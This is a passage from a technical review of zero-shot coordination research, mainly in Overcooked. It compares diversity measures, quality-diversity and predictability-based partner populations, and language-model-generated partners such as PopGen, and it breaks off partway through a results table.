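Teiletche and colleagues tested an Overcooked self-play agent with four scripted partners. The agent served 5.55 soups per game with a partner who loads the pot and starts it cooking. With a partner who loads the pot but doesn't start it, the agent picked up more than 22 dishes per game but never served a soup, because it never started the pot either. The other two partners serve soup but don't fetch onions, and the agent never fetched any. Its average across the four partners was about 1.4 soups per game, all from games with the first partner.

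The interquartile mean can hide such failures even better. In the BR-Prox example, raising the score with Partner D from 0 to 80 would leave the result at 0.675. The worst-case score does the opposite and counts only the least successful partnership:

$$J_{\text{worst}}(\pi)=\min_i\ \frac{J(\pi,\pi_i)}{J(\text{BR}_i,\pi_i)}$$

In that example, it would rise from 0 to 0.5. But a worst-case score can depend on one strange partner or a few unlucky games, and a single partner that sabotages the game could reduce every cooperator's score to zero. Averaging the lowest quarter of the ratios would be less erratic and would still reveal failures. Reporting results separately for each partner would also show which conventions or jobs a cooperator can't handle.

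### Does Overcooked test coordination?

Gessler and colleagues found that varied starting points removed much of the gap between self-play and cross-play, and concluded that the original Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. Both cooks see everything, so neither has to tell the other anything, and most kitchens have few good strategies, so partners have little room to choose different ones.

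OvercookedV2 is designed to make the cooks exchange information. Each cook sees only nearby squares, and only one can see which recipe to make. In one type of kitchen, that cook can give up points to press a button that reveals the recipe to the other. In another, the cooks learn whether a dish was right only after delivering it. In a third, one cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients the other puts in the pot. The cooks can lose points for mistakes, so scores can be negative. The table shows self-play and cross-play scores in the simplest kitchen of each type.

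| Method | Button: self-play | Cross-play | Delivery feedback: self-play | Cross-play | Ingredients: self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 | −55 | 145 | −81 | 172 | 36 |
| Self-play, varied starts | 156 | −17 | 161 | −55 | 170 | 112 |
| Other-Play | 122 | 4 | 121 | −3 | 149 | 47 |
| FCP | 64 | 46 | 35 | 6 | 22 | 1 |

Varied starting points no longer solve the problem in the first two kitchens, where agents must agree on what their signals mean. They still help a lot in the third, so the new game doesn't test conventions alone. FCP has the smallest gaps mainly because it plays badly even with itself. Gessler and colleagues suggest that a larger training population might have helped it.

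Some researchers still treat the gap in the original game as a sign that agents depend on familiar partners. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), self-play agents in Cramped Room scored 253 with themselves and 187 with one another. Gessler and colleagues found a gap of only 2 points in the same kitchen, so the size of the gap seems to depend on how researchers train the agents.

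Their criticism also applies most directly to partners from separate runs of one method, which tend to find similar strategies. Scripted partners that never do certain jobs pose a different problem because the cooperator has to work out which jobs to do. That may be why modelling the partner helped in JaxAHT's Overcooked tests. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) uses OvercookedV2 and tests new partners and new kitchens separately, which makes it easier to tell whether the difficulty comes from the partner or the kitchen.

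### Using quality-diversity search to find weaknesses

Quality-diversity search can generate test situations as well as partners. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (MADRID; Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) uses MAP-Elites to search for football positions that expose mistakes by TiZero, a strong team of trained agents. The archive sorts positions by the ball's location and favours those where another team would do better than TiZero against the same opponent. In about 90% of the positions found, a nominally weaker team outperformed TiZero. TiZero's mistakes included passing to offside players and shooting into its own goal. The study did not test TiZero's players with unfamiliar teammates, but a similar search could look for kitchen layouts or starting positions in which a cooperator fails.

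## Does a more diverse training population make a better cooperator?

Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, tested whether a more varied population trains a better cooperator, which is the assumption behind most methods for producing training partners. They compared a quality-diversity (QD) population with four others in Overcooked. The QD population had the most varied behaviour of the five, but the cooperator trained with it performed worst.

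### How the search produced its partners

Each pair of cooks starts as copies of an agent trained with PPO, and the search changes only the last layer of each cook's network. It scores each pair by discounted return and places it in the 1,000-cell archive according to the pair's counts of onions, dishes and ingredients.

Eight copies of CMA-ES run in parallel, guided by CMA-MAE's acceptance thresholds, and each proposes 30 pairs per round. Hedayatian and colleagues add another 64 pairs per round through team crossover, as in Mix-ME, which produces (A1, B2) and (B1, A2) from two random archived pairs, (A1, A2) and (B1, B2). They also restart each of the eight searches every 25 rounds from a random pair in the archive. Some of those pairs come from crossover, so CMA-ES can then try to improve them.

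Each round tests 304 pairs, so the budget of 25,000 tests allows about 82 rounds and three restarts. This averages 25 tests per cell, compared with 2,500 in the longest Hanabi searches. The Overcooked search needed fewer tests partly because it began with a cook that could already make soup.

### Five populations compared

The researchers took the rival populations, of 36 agents each, from ZSC-Eval. These were made with Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP), TrajeDi and Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP). The researchers trained a cooperator with each population for 50 million steps, using the same algorithm and network type and three random seeds. They then tested the cooperators with ZSC-Eval's held-out partners. The table gives averages over six kitchens.

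| Population | Score with held-out partners | Partner-swapping test | Event dispersion | Joint dispersion | Skill variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 0.51 | 32.81 | 8.61 | 9.22 | 14.32 |
| MEP | 0.47 | 9.82 | 6.65 | 7.50 | 16.97 |
| TrajeDi | 0.46 | 6.59 | 7.24 | 7.99 | 16.24 |
| FCP | 0.38 | 11.84 | 7.46 | 8.20 | 16.36 |
| QD | 0.24 | −8.55 | 10.34 | 10.72 | 4.77 |

The score with held-out partners is a normalised average return. Skill variance is the variance of the teams' average returns. Event dispersion describes how widely the teams differ in the jobs they do. Each team has a list of event counts, scaled from 0 to 10, and the lists for a whole population form a cloud of points. The dispersion is

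$$V=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\log(\lambda_i+\varepsilon)$$

where $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_5$ are the variances of the cloud along its five widest directions, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Joint dispersion adds each team's return to its list of counts.

The gaps in the table are hard to interpret because the scale is logarithmic. With natural logarithms, the QD population's lead of 1.73 over HSP means about 40% more variance in each of the five directions, and its lead of 3.69 over MEP means about twice the variance in each.

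Event dispersion also favors some methods. The QD search looks for cooks with different event counts and HSP rewards cooks for different events, so it isn't surprising that these two populations score highest. A high dispersion doesn't show that the cooks follow more conventions or need more kinds of teammate.

### The partner-swapping test

Hedayatian and colleagues suspected that the QD population had failed to teach its cooperator to pay attention to its partner. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to infer what others believe and intend, and the study tests one small part of it. The cooperator plays the first half of a game with training partner $i$ and the second half with training partner $j$. If $J_{ij}$ is the average return for that game and $J_{ii}$ is the return when partner $i$ stays throughout, the cost of the swap is

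$$\Delta_{ij}=J_{ii}-J_{ij}$$

The test averages this drop in performance over all pairs of partners. A cooperator that has worked out how its first partner behaves should misjudge the second, which makes the drop positive.

A cooperator that serves soup for onion cooks and fetches onions for servers might score 200 with either type, but only 160 if the partner changes halfway, because it needs time to detect the change. Its average loss from the switch is 40 points. Another cooperator that always serves might score 200 with an onion cook, 40 with a server and 120 with half a game of each. It loses 80 points when a server replaces an onion cook and gains 80 in the opposite switch, so its average loss is zero. The test therefore separates the effect of changing strategy from the effect of getting a better or worse partner.

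The HSP cooperator lost 32.81 points on average, while the QD cooperator gained 8.55. Hedayatian and colleagues conclude that the QD cooperator probably followed much the same policy with every partner. Ni and colleagues expect a single cooperator trained with a large population to do the same.

But a policy that ignores its partner should score about zero, so something else must explain the gain. The partners' work may be complementary. If a cook who only serves replaces one who only fills pots, the team may deliver soups that it could not have delivered with either cook for the whole game. Such combinations could be common in a population chosen for cooks who do different amounts of each job. The test has another weakness, since a cooperator that recognised a new partner within a few steps would also score near zero, despite being the most adaptable. And because the cost is a difference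 in returns, a cooperator with higher returns can lose more.

### What five populations can establish

The study summarises the table with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings. For $n$ populations whose two ranks differ by $d$, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

| Population | Rank with held-out partners | Rank for event dispersion | $d^2$ | Rank for swapping test | $d^2$ |
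|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| MEP | 2 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| TrajeDi | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| FCP | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| QD | 5 | 1 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 28 | | 6 |

Event dispersion has a correlation of $1-168/120=-0.4$ with held-out performance, and the swapping test has a correlation of $1-36/120=0.7$. Joint dispersion gives the same ranking as event dispersion, and skill variance has a correlation of 0.3. Hedayatian and colleagues call the swapping test a good indicator of cooperation with strangers and population diversity a poor one.

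Five populations are too few to support either claim. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation of 0.7 or more would still occur 12% of the time (14 of the 120 possible orderings), and one of −0.4 or less 26% of the time (31 of 120). The correlations also depend heavily on the QD population. Without it, the correlation rises from −0.4 to 0.2 for event dispersion, falls from 0.7 to 0.4 for the swapping test, and falls from 0.3 to −0.4 for skill variance.

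The QD population had more variety in its jobs than any of the others, but the cooperator trained with it scored less than half as much as the best one. This counterexample refutes the claim that more variety of this kind always helps. It doesn't show that the variety caused the poor result, because the QD population differed from the others in several other ways.

### Other explanations for the result

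Every population had the same training algorithm, training length and test partners, which rules out differences in those as the cause. The study does not rule out most other explanations.

The QD partners varied much less in skill than the other four populations, with a variance of 4.77 compared with 14 to 17. Hedayatian and colleagues attribute the wider range in the other populations to checkpoints saved at different stages of training. ZSC-Eval's usual test set includes half-skilled partners, so a cooperator that had never practised with any might do badly. Among the other four populations, the one with the least variance did best, but their variances are so similar that this is weak evidence about a population with a third as much. The paper also gives no average return for the QD partners, so they could be uniformly good or uniformly mediocre.

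All the QD partners also descend from one trained agent and share every layer of its network except the last. They may have inherited its route around the kitchen, the counter it uses most and how it gives way in a corridor. The search could then produce partners that handle different numbers of onions but follow the same conventions. Running searches from several separately trained agents would test this, but the study used only one starting agent.

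The three measures may also miss what matters to a teammate. Rahman and colleagues found this problem in a game where two agents must meet at one of several points. A rival method produced teammates that differed only superficially, which would not have trained a robust cooperator, while BRDiv's teammates went to all the rewarding points. Hedayatian and colleagues didn't check whether their QD partners needed different responses, for example by training a best response to each. Variety in events can't be useless in itself, though, since HSP had the second-highest event dispersion and produced the best cooperator.

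Population size may matter too, but the paper doesn't give the number of QD partners used in training. With 36 partners, the cooperator would have played about 3,500 of its 125,000 training games with each. If the researchers had used all of a full archive, it would have played only 125 games with each pair of cooks. With so little practice per partner, it might reasonably settle for a single strategy.

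The last possible explanation is that the test partners resemble HSP's training partners, since both learn from random rewards for events. This could explain why HSP came first, but it less easily explains why QD finished behind FCP, MEP and TrajeDi, which have no such rewards. Simmons and colleagues handled this problem more thoroughly in their spacecraft game by training ten cooperators with each of four methods and testing them all with partners from all four, in 96,000 games. Using the same design in Overcooked would show whether the QD cooperator does badly with everyone or only with certain kinds of partners.

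### Specialised partners

A population can also look varied because each of its members is inconsistent. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2024), in *Diversity Is Not All You Need*, separate this from real differences between partners. They use an Overcooked kitchen with six recipes and record which recipe $X$ a team completes. For a population of partners $\pi_i$, they define

$$D=H(X),\qquad S=-\mathbb{E}_i\left[H(X\mid\pi_i)\right],\qquad O=1-\mathbb{E}_i\left[R(\pi_{\text{OG}},\pi_i)\right]$$

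Diversity $D$ is the entropy of the recipes made by the population as a whole. Specialisation $S$ is highest when each partner makes only one recipe. Overfitness $O$ is the partners' failure rate when they play with an "oracle generalist", $\pi_{\text{OG}}$, which serves as the standard for a capable teammate. A partner that sabotages unfamiliar teammates would fail even with this agent, so its overfitness is high.

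Diversity and specialisation add up to the mutual information between partner and recipe, which is how much knowing the partner reduces uncertainty about what it will cook. Here are the values for three imaginary populations of six partners.

| Population | $D$ | $S$ | $D+S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each partner always makes a different recipe | 1.79 | 0 | 1.79 |
| Every partner picks one of the six at random | 1.79 | −1.79 | 0 |
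| Every partner always makes the same recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two populations are equally diverse, but only the first gives the cooperator any reason to learn whom it is playing with. In the experiments, cooperators trained with unspecialised or overfit partners were less robust than those trained with specialists. Cooperators trained with unspecialised partners mostly made two of the six recipes.

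Charakorn and colleagues found that training partners to score badly with one another, as LIPO does, made them diverse and specialised but also overfit. Mixed-play, which CoMeDi uses to counter sabotage, reduced the overfitting but could also remove the partners' specialities. They propose SpecTRL, which trains a new partner to score well with each original one. The new partner must get the original to cooperate to earn a reward, so it learns the speciality without the sabotage. A second version also trains the new partner to imitate the original's actions, which makes training more stable. Cooperators trained with the new partners were more robust than those trained with the originals.

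This suggests another possible weakness in the QD population. An archive can store a cook because of one unusual game, and a cook whose counts vary from game to game isn't the specialist that its cell implies. Hedayatian and colleagues measured how much their partners differed from one another but not how consistent each one was.

### Partners who are easy or hard to predict

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Diversifying Training Pool Predictability for Zero-shot Coordination*, choose partners by how predictable they are. While a group of agents trains by self-play, a separate network, the observer, learns to predict each agent's next action and intention. An agent's predictability is

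$$\sigma=-\frac{1}{M}\sum\left(l_a+l_g\right)$$

over $M$ recorded examples, where $l_a$ and $l_g$ are minus the logarithms of the probabilities that the observer gave to the action and the intention that followed. An action to which it gave a 90% chance adds 0.11 to the loss, while one to which it gave a one-in-six chance adds 1.79.

The partner population comes from a memory of 36 saved agents, divided into segments by predictability. When the memory is full, a new agent replaces the oldest one in the largest segment. This keeps the segments balanced and gradually replaces early, clumsy agents with later ones that are about as predictable.

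Nguyen and colleagues compared their cooperators with four others in two kitchens. BDP gives each partner an identity and trains it to behave differently from the rest. The last two columns show their own method with and without intention prediction.

| Test partners | FCP | TrajeDi | MEP | BDP | Actions only | Actions and intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agents, Asymmetric Advantages | 271 | 252 | 274 | 278 | 294 | 299 |
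| Self-play agents, Coordination Ring | 103 | 108 | 112 | 112 | 121 | 120 |
| Human model, Asymmetric Advantages | 229 | 232 | 241 | 255 | 261 | 277 |
| Human model, Coordination Ring | 88 | 100 | 104 | 105 | 103 | 114 |
| Scripted agents, average | 278 | 295 | 260 | 298 | 309 | 307 |

The full version scored higher than all four other methods in every row, though only 3% higher than BDP when paired with scripted agents. The version without intentions scored slightly lower than MEP and BDP when paired with the human model in Coordination Ring.

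The lead may come from more practice with competent partners rather than from the more deliberate mix of predictability. FCP's population had 12 agents from the early stage of training, before they reached half their best score, while the new populations had seven and five. However, in a further test, a cooperator trained only with fully trained partners did worse with random partners than the cooperators from the mixed populations did, and one trained only with unpredictable partners did worst overall.

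### More partners

Adding partners is the simplest way to increase variety. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained populations of one, two, four and eight agents in four games, and also populations of 16 in Capture the Flag. The agents in a population learned by playing with one another, so the study had no separate cooperator. The researchers measured variety by expected action variation, the estimated chance that two randomly chosen agents would act differently in the same situation.

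Actions varied more in larger populations in all four games, but agents from those populations played better in only two. In Overcooked, scores rose significantly, mostly when the population grew from one agent to two. Capture the Flag showed the same pattern. The table gives Elo ratings, which measure skill from wins and losses.

| Population size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
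| Elo rating | 751 | 936 | 1042 | 1123 | 1145 |

Agents trained only with copies of themselves did as well as agents from populations of eight in HarvestPatch, where six players gather apples that regrow only if some are left, and in Traffic Navigation, where eight players try to reach their goals without colliding. Whether a more diverse population helps therefore depends on the game as well as on action variation.

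*Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents to adapt to new partners, with 15, 30 or 45 training partners and the same total amount of training. Cooperation with new partners improved with each increase, even though the agent practised less with each training partner. In another test, the agent trained with 60 partners from one part of the range of behaviour and was tested with partners from the rest. It adapted less well, but this split also made the test harder because the new partners were less like the training partners.

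Larger populations of neural networks use much more memory and computation. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) reduce both with ScaPT, in which all the partners share most of one network and each has only a small output section of its own. They applied the same design to TrajeDi and MEP and varied the population size in five-player Hanabi. The table shows average scores with 40 agents from four self-play methods.

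| Partners in training | TrajeDi | MEP | ScaPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.71 | 7.08 | 6.18 |
| 5 | 8.38 | 8.84 | 11.35 |
| 8 | 9.86 | 10.48 | 11.39 |
| 15 | 9.01 | 8.25 | 9.10 |

All three methods improved greatly between two and five partners, and all scored lower with 15 than with eight. Each entry had only four training runs, and many of the scores varied by more than a point between runs, so the best size could be anywhere between five and 15. Training length didn't increase with the population, which may explain some of the decline. ScaPT's diversity term may also have become too strong. It penalises a partner for valuing the actions that another would take and sums the penalties over all the others, so each action incurs four penalties in a population of five and 14 in a population of 15.

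Hui and colleagues also varied the weight of this term in two-player Hanabi while keeping the rest of the method the same. With a weight of 0, the training partners soon chose the same action in almost every situation, and the cooperator scored well in training but poorly with unfamiliar partners. A weight of 1 kept the training partners different and improved the results with unfamiliar partners. A weight of 10 made the training partners no more varied than a weight of 1 did, and it lowered their self-play scores.

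This isolates the effect of variety better than a comparison between methods, where many things change at once. But it compares varied partners with near-identical ones, so it doesn't show what happens when an already varied population becomes more varied.

### Which kinds of variety have helped

The best-supported gain comes from training with a few partners who act differently from one another instead of a population of near-copies. This gain appears in Overcooked, Capture the Flag and Hanabi, and most of it comes from the first two to eight partners. It requires competent partners and a game in which a teammate's habits affect what the cooperator should do.

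Beyond that point, the kind of variety seems to matter more than the amount. Partners that reliably pursue different goals have helped when they also cooperate with unfamiliar agents, although the clearest evidence comes from one kitchen with distinct recipes. Mixing levels of skill or predictability has produced smaller gains, and no experiment has fully separated these from the benefit of fewer incompetent partners. HSP's result suggests that variety in event counts can be useful, but the QD result shows that it isn't sufficient. A fairer test of QD would draw 36 partners from archives with several different starting agents, add half-trained versions of each, and check that the partners need different responses.

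Varied partners may also help more when the environment varies. McKee and colleagues trained self-play agents in up to 10,000 computer-generated kitchens and tested them in 100 new ones. With about 1,000 training kitchens, agents did nearly as well in new kitchens as in familiar ones, and pairs scored higher when either member had trained in more kitchens. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines both kinds of variety in a method called CECP. Its partners differ in their actions only about as much as FCP's, but in a foraging game with new goal locations, CECP agents had a smaller gap between self-play and cross-play than agents from CEC, a method that varies the environment but not the partners.

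## Can language models help generate varied partners?

A quality-diversity (QD) search varies its partners only along measures someone has chosen, and the three event counts in the Overcooked study may have missed what matters to a teammate. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, are another source of variety. If a researcher asks one for ten ways to play a cooking game, it might describe one cook who only loads the pot and another who waits by the stove with a dish. The hard part is turning each description into a partner that plays that way.

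### Acting, writing rewards and writing code

A language model can help generate varied partners in three ways. It can act as the partner, reading a description of the game before each decision and choosing the next move. It can write a reward function, such as one point for each onion in the pot, which is used to train a neural network by trial and error. Or it can write the partner's policy as code, with rules such as walking to the onions if its hands are empty and to the pot if it is holding an onion.

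Teiletche and colleagues compared all three while developing PopGen, which uses code. They tested them in Overcooked, Level-Based Foraging and two simpler games. In Rendezvous, two agents score by meeting at the same one of four landmarks. In Predator-Prey, either agent can catch a rabbit for 0.5 points, but both are needed to catch a stag for 2 points. The table gives average times and adherence, which is the share of test games in which another model judged that the partner behaved as described.

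| | Model acts | Model writes reward | Model writes code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to make a partner | none | 2,879 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Time to play a game | 110 seconds | 12 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Adherence, Level-Based Foraging | 25% | 13% | 61% |
| Adherence, Rendezvous | 33% | 49% | 67% |
| Adherence, Predator-Prey | 93% | 71% | 74% |
| Adherence, Overcooked | 45% | 41% | 63% |
| Adherence, average | 49% | 43% | 66% |

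Having a language model write partners as code takes by far the least time. Training a network on a reward function written by the model took 48 minutes per partner. A model that chooses the partner's actions itself needs no preparation, but 10,000 practice games with it would take almost 13 days if they ran one after another.

Code also matched the descriptions best in three of the four games. A reward shapes behaviour only indirectly, and Teiletche and colleagues suggest that small changes to the reward often fail to distinguish between a few possible moves. The acting model did best in Predator-Prey but did poorly in games that need longer plans.

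Two partners can follow the same description and still have incompatible conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) tested this with nine small games. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog and can signal to Bob by switching on a light. The pair gains 10 points if Bob names the animal correctly and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can instead give up 5 points to remove the wall between Bob and the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. Strangers should choose this, because they have no way to know whether the light means "cat" or "dog". But Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat", while GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog" and called that the natural reading. Pairs of different models scored well below 5, although they were told to play well with independently developed partners.

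More capable models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

Hayler and colleagues found the same problem in code. When they asked models to write policies for both players, policies from the same program worked together better than policies from separate programs. This mismatch is bad for cooperation but could help a researcher build a population, since repeated requests may produce partners with different conventions. As with random seeds, though, the researcher doesn't control which conventions appear.

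### A quality-diversity search over prompts

In *Algorithmic Prompt Generation for Diverse Human-like Teaming and Communication*, Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) use language models as the players and search over the prompts that steer them. Their method, PLAN-QD, looks for pairs of personality prompts that make two cooks divide the work in different ways in Steakhouse, a game similar to Overcooked but with longer recipes. The cooks grill meat, rinse dirty plates and, for some orders, chop onions. They earn 100 points for each dish they deliver in the requested order and 20 for each dish they deliver out of order.

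Each cook's model receives the cook's personality, the rules, the state of the kitchen and a short history of actions and messages. It then picks a job, such as fetching meat, and can send its teammate a message. An ordinary planning program works out the individual steps.

The objective is the team's score. The three measures are the differences between the first and second cook in meat put on the grill, onions chopped and dishes served. If the first cook grills eight pieces of meat and the second grills two, the first measure is 6. The search is a version of MAP-Elites:

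1. Start with two copies of one prompt, which describes a single-minded cook who rarely communicates.
2. Pick a random pair of prompts from the archive and a random direction for the measures, such as more meat on the grill for the first cook.
3. Ask a language model to rewrite each personality to push the cooks in that direction.
4. Run four games with the new pair and take the median score and measures.
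5. Keep or discard the pair by the usual MAP-Elites rule.

The rewriting step replaces random mutation and aims at a chosen kind of behaviour, which may be why the search used only 100 tests, compared with a million in the longest Hanabi runs. However, the measures are coarse. A pair who grill two pieces of meat each and a pair who grill ten each both have a difference of zero, so the two pairs can compete for the same cell.

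Srikanth and colleagues compared these teams with people. They recruited 54 participants, who played in pairs in four kitchens. The analysis covers 48 of them, in 12 pairs who could talk over Zoom and 12 who could not communicate. They also ran PLAN-QD with and without messages and checked whether communication changed four quantities in the same direction as it did for people.

Two of these quantities need defining. For each dish, contribution is

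$$\frac{\min(n_1,n_2)}{n_1+n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of jobs the two players did for it. The result ranges from 0, when one player did everything, to 0.5 for an equal split. Specialisation is the share of a player's actions that belong to their most common type of job, out of four types. The table shows the percentage change that came with communication, first for people and then for PLAN-QD.

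| | Open | Ring | Hallway | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −2.7 / −5.0 | −4.3 / −6.9 | +1.0 / +1.6 | +24.6 / +37.2 |
| Delay between actions | +4.7 / +1.2 | +7.4 / −3.6 | −6.6 / +4.1 | −20.7 / −2.0 |
| Contribution | −3.8 / −2.3 | +7.7 / +9.3 | +8.4 / +1.0 | +19.8 / +8.2 |
| Specialisation | +4.2 / +2.4 | −7.3 / +4.2 | −1.8 / +0.7 | +9.4 / +8.9 |

The directions match in 12 of the 16 cases. If each match were a coin toss, 12 or more would match 3.8% of the time, so Srikanth and colleagues treat the result as partial support for their method. That calculation assumes 16 independent cases, but the four quantities in each kitchen come from the same games. The human changes are also uncertain, because communication had no statistically significant effect on score in any single kitchen, and a change of 1% in the hallway could easily reverse with another 24 pairs. The clearest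 agreement is in Forced Coordination, where talking seems to help people most and messages also helped the artificial teams.

PLAN-QD also produced more variety than asking a language model for 100 random pairs of personalities. Its average coverage for pairs of the measures it searched over was higher in all four kitchens, with and without communication. One of the largest gaps was in the hallway without communication, where coverage averaged 38.3% for PLAN-QD and 24.5% for the random pairs. PLAN-QD's coverage was also higher for measures outside the search. But the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the archive, because the model generating the random pairs wasn't told which behaviours to vary. A list of personalities written for particular workloads would have been a stronger baseline.

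Some PLAN-QD teams matched extreme human behaviour that the random personalities missed. Others behaved in ways that no human pair did, such as teams in the open kitchen whose second cook picked up far more meat than the first. This may be less novel than it sounds, since in some human pairs the first cook picked up far more, and both players in that kitchen can reach everything.

Srikanth and colleagues did not train a cooperator with any of these teams. They wanted to model how people work together, and the computation required would have made training difficult. Their experiments took six to nine days on eight graphics processors to play 6,400 games, and each game needed 150 to 250 requests to a language model. The cooperators in the Overcooked study of QD populations each played about 125,000 games, nearly 20 times as many.

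One way to reduce the computation is distillation, which trains a small, fast model to imitate a large one. *Distilling Task-Level Coordination Policies for Generalizable Multi-Agent Cooperation* uses distillation to transfer coordination strategies from language models to lightweight agents, which then cooperate well in new tasks and with different team sizes. A distilled PLAN-QD archive might need little enough computation to train with, provided the small agents differed from each other as the originals did.

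### Rewards chosen or written by a language model

In the simplest version of the second approach, the designer lists the events and a language model chooses only the reward for each. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026) did this for Overcooked in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for ten sets of weights for events such as picking up a dish or standing near a pot, and gave it the game's code and the results of 41 earlier sets. They then trained a TrajeDi population with its own cooperator for each new set, and the ten cooperators voted on every move.

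They compared this with four other ways to fill the ten places. The first used a small neural network, trained on the same 41 results, to predict the scores of 1,000 random sets and kept the best. The second spread the weights evenly over their range, the third used random weights, and the fourth used ten copies of the default weights. The table shows average rewards for the game's real objective with unfamiliar partners, which had trained with their own random weights.

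| Choice of weights | Random3 | Random0 Medium | Unident S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 104 | 47 | 73 |
| Small neural network | 123 | 59 | 79 |
| Evenly spread | 131 | 59 | 70 |
| Random | 86 | 49 | 54 |
| Default weights ten times | 67 | 36 | 36 |

The language model's weights beat the default ones in all three kitchens, but the small network's weights beat the language model's in all three, and evenly spread weights beat them in two. Both alternatives need much less computation than a large language model. The test partners probably favoured the evenly spread weights, because their own random weights could fall anywhere in the same range. Powell and colleagues also found that the small network's sets of weights varied least, covering 63% of the range on average compared with 83% for the language model's, so wider variety in the rewards did not by itself make a better cooperator.

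A language model can contribute more when it invents the behaviour as well as the numbers. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) do this in *LLM-Assisted Semantically Diverse Teammate Generation for Efficient Multi-agent Coordination* with SemDiv, a method that adds one partner at a time. A language model describes a new way to cooperate and turns the description into a reward function, and a partner trains on that reward. SemDiv then checks that the partner's behaviour is meaningful, new and consistent with the description. If the partner passes, the cooperator learns to work with it and the process repeats.

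The model can avoid repeating itself because it takes earlier proposals into account when making each new one. This gives semantic diversity, which is variety in what the partners are trying to do rather than in their individual moves. Partners 1 and 2 in the earlier kitchen example would probably share a description, even though they walk round the counter in opposite directions.

SemDiv also uses the descriptions after training. The cooperator has specialised policies for different partners, and a language model chooses among them by reasoning about a new partner's behaviour. Li, Yuan and colleagues tested SemDiv with five unseen partners in each of four environments, and report better coordination than earlier methods. However, this result combines the effects of two advantages, a different training population and a way to recognise partners. SemDiv also found behaviours that the earlier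 methods never reached, and Li and colleagues conclude that varying the training procedure often fails to produce meaningfully different partners.

### How PopGen writes its partners

PopGen (October 2026) describes all its partners before building any. A language model reads a description of the game and proposes behaviours in small batches, each with a probability. Asking for probabilities, a technique called verbalised sampling, encourages less obvious answers. PopGen collects twice as many behaviours as it needs, then asks the model to merge duplicates and keep the best. Selecting afterwards lets the model propose a wide range of behaviours without leaving poor ones in the final set.

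To measure semantic diversity, PopGen converts each description into an embedding $e_k$, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The diversity of $K$ descriptions is the average distance between their embeddings:

$$D=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k<l}\sqrt{2\,(1-e_k\cdot e_l)}$$

Each embedding has length 1, so the distance between two embeddings is 0 if their texts are identical and 1.41 if $e_k\cdot e_l=0$. A language model also scores the quality of each description, giving up to five points each for realism, relevance to the game and specificity. This score doesn't measure how well the partner plays.

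Teiletche and colleagues compared several ways of generating sets of 30 behaviours. Asking for each behaviour separately produced the highest-quality descriptions, scoring 14.45 out of 15, but many were similar and diversity was only 0.446. Verbalised sampling alone raised diversity to 0.726 but lowered quality to 12.03. PopGen achieved about the same diversity (0.728) with a higher quality of 12.74. Compared with SemDiv's method of proposing behaviours, PopGen's diversity was 30% higher and its quality 6% lower.

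PopGen then turns each description into a short Python program. The new partner plays several games with a fixed teammate, and a model that can read images checks the screenshots and game records. Adherence is the fraction of games that pass:

$$\text{Adh}(\pi,b)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m$$

where $b$ is the description, $M$ is the number of games, and $v_m$ is 1 if game $m$ matches the description and 0 otherwise. If adherence is too low, another language model, the advisor, studies the failures and suggests corrections, and the first model rewrites the program. In one foraging example, the advisor's feedback led to a version that no longer confused north with south and that kept the same target for three steps instead of dithering. Without the advisor, the rewrite tried to collect food without checking that the teammate was close enough to help.

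The experiments allowed up to five attempts. In the starting positions used for these corrections, average adherence rose from 57% on the first attempt to 80% on the best. In new positions it rose from 57% to 66%, so some of the corrections helped only in familiar situations. PopGen keeps the best attempt even if none reaches the target, so a population can include partners that follow their descriptions only some of the time.

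The last stage trains a cooperator with PPO while the partners stay fixed. As in MEP, the cooperator practises more often with partners it finds difficult, which makes it harder to neglect them. With four partners, the one it scores best with appears in 10% of games, and the others appear in 20%, 30% and 40%, in order of increasing difficulty.

### Average and worst-case results

Teiletche and colleagues tested the cooperators with four scripted partners per game, which they had specified in advance without a language model. The training populations for PopGen, self-play, MEP and CoMeDi each had four partners, and FCP's had 12. The next table shows average scores, with standard deviations over five runs.

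| Population | Rendezvous | Foraging | Predator-Prey | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 1.70 ± 0.56 | 0.87 ± 0.07 | 1.59 ± 0.08 | 121 ± 59 |
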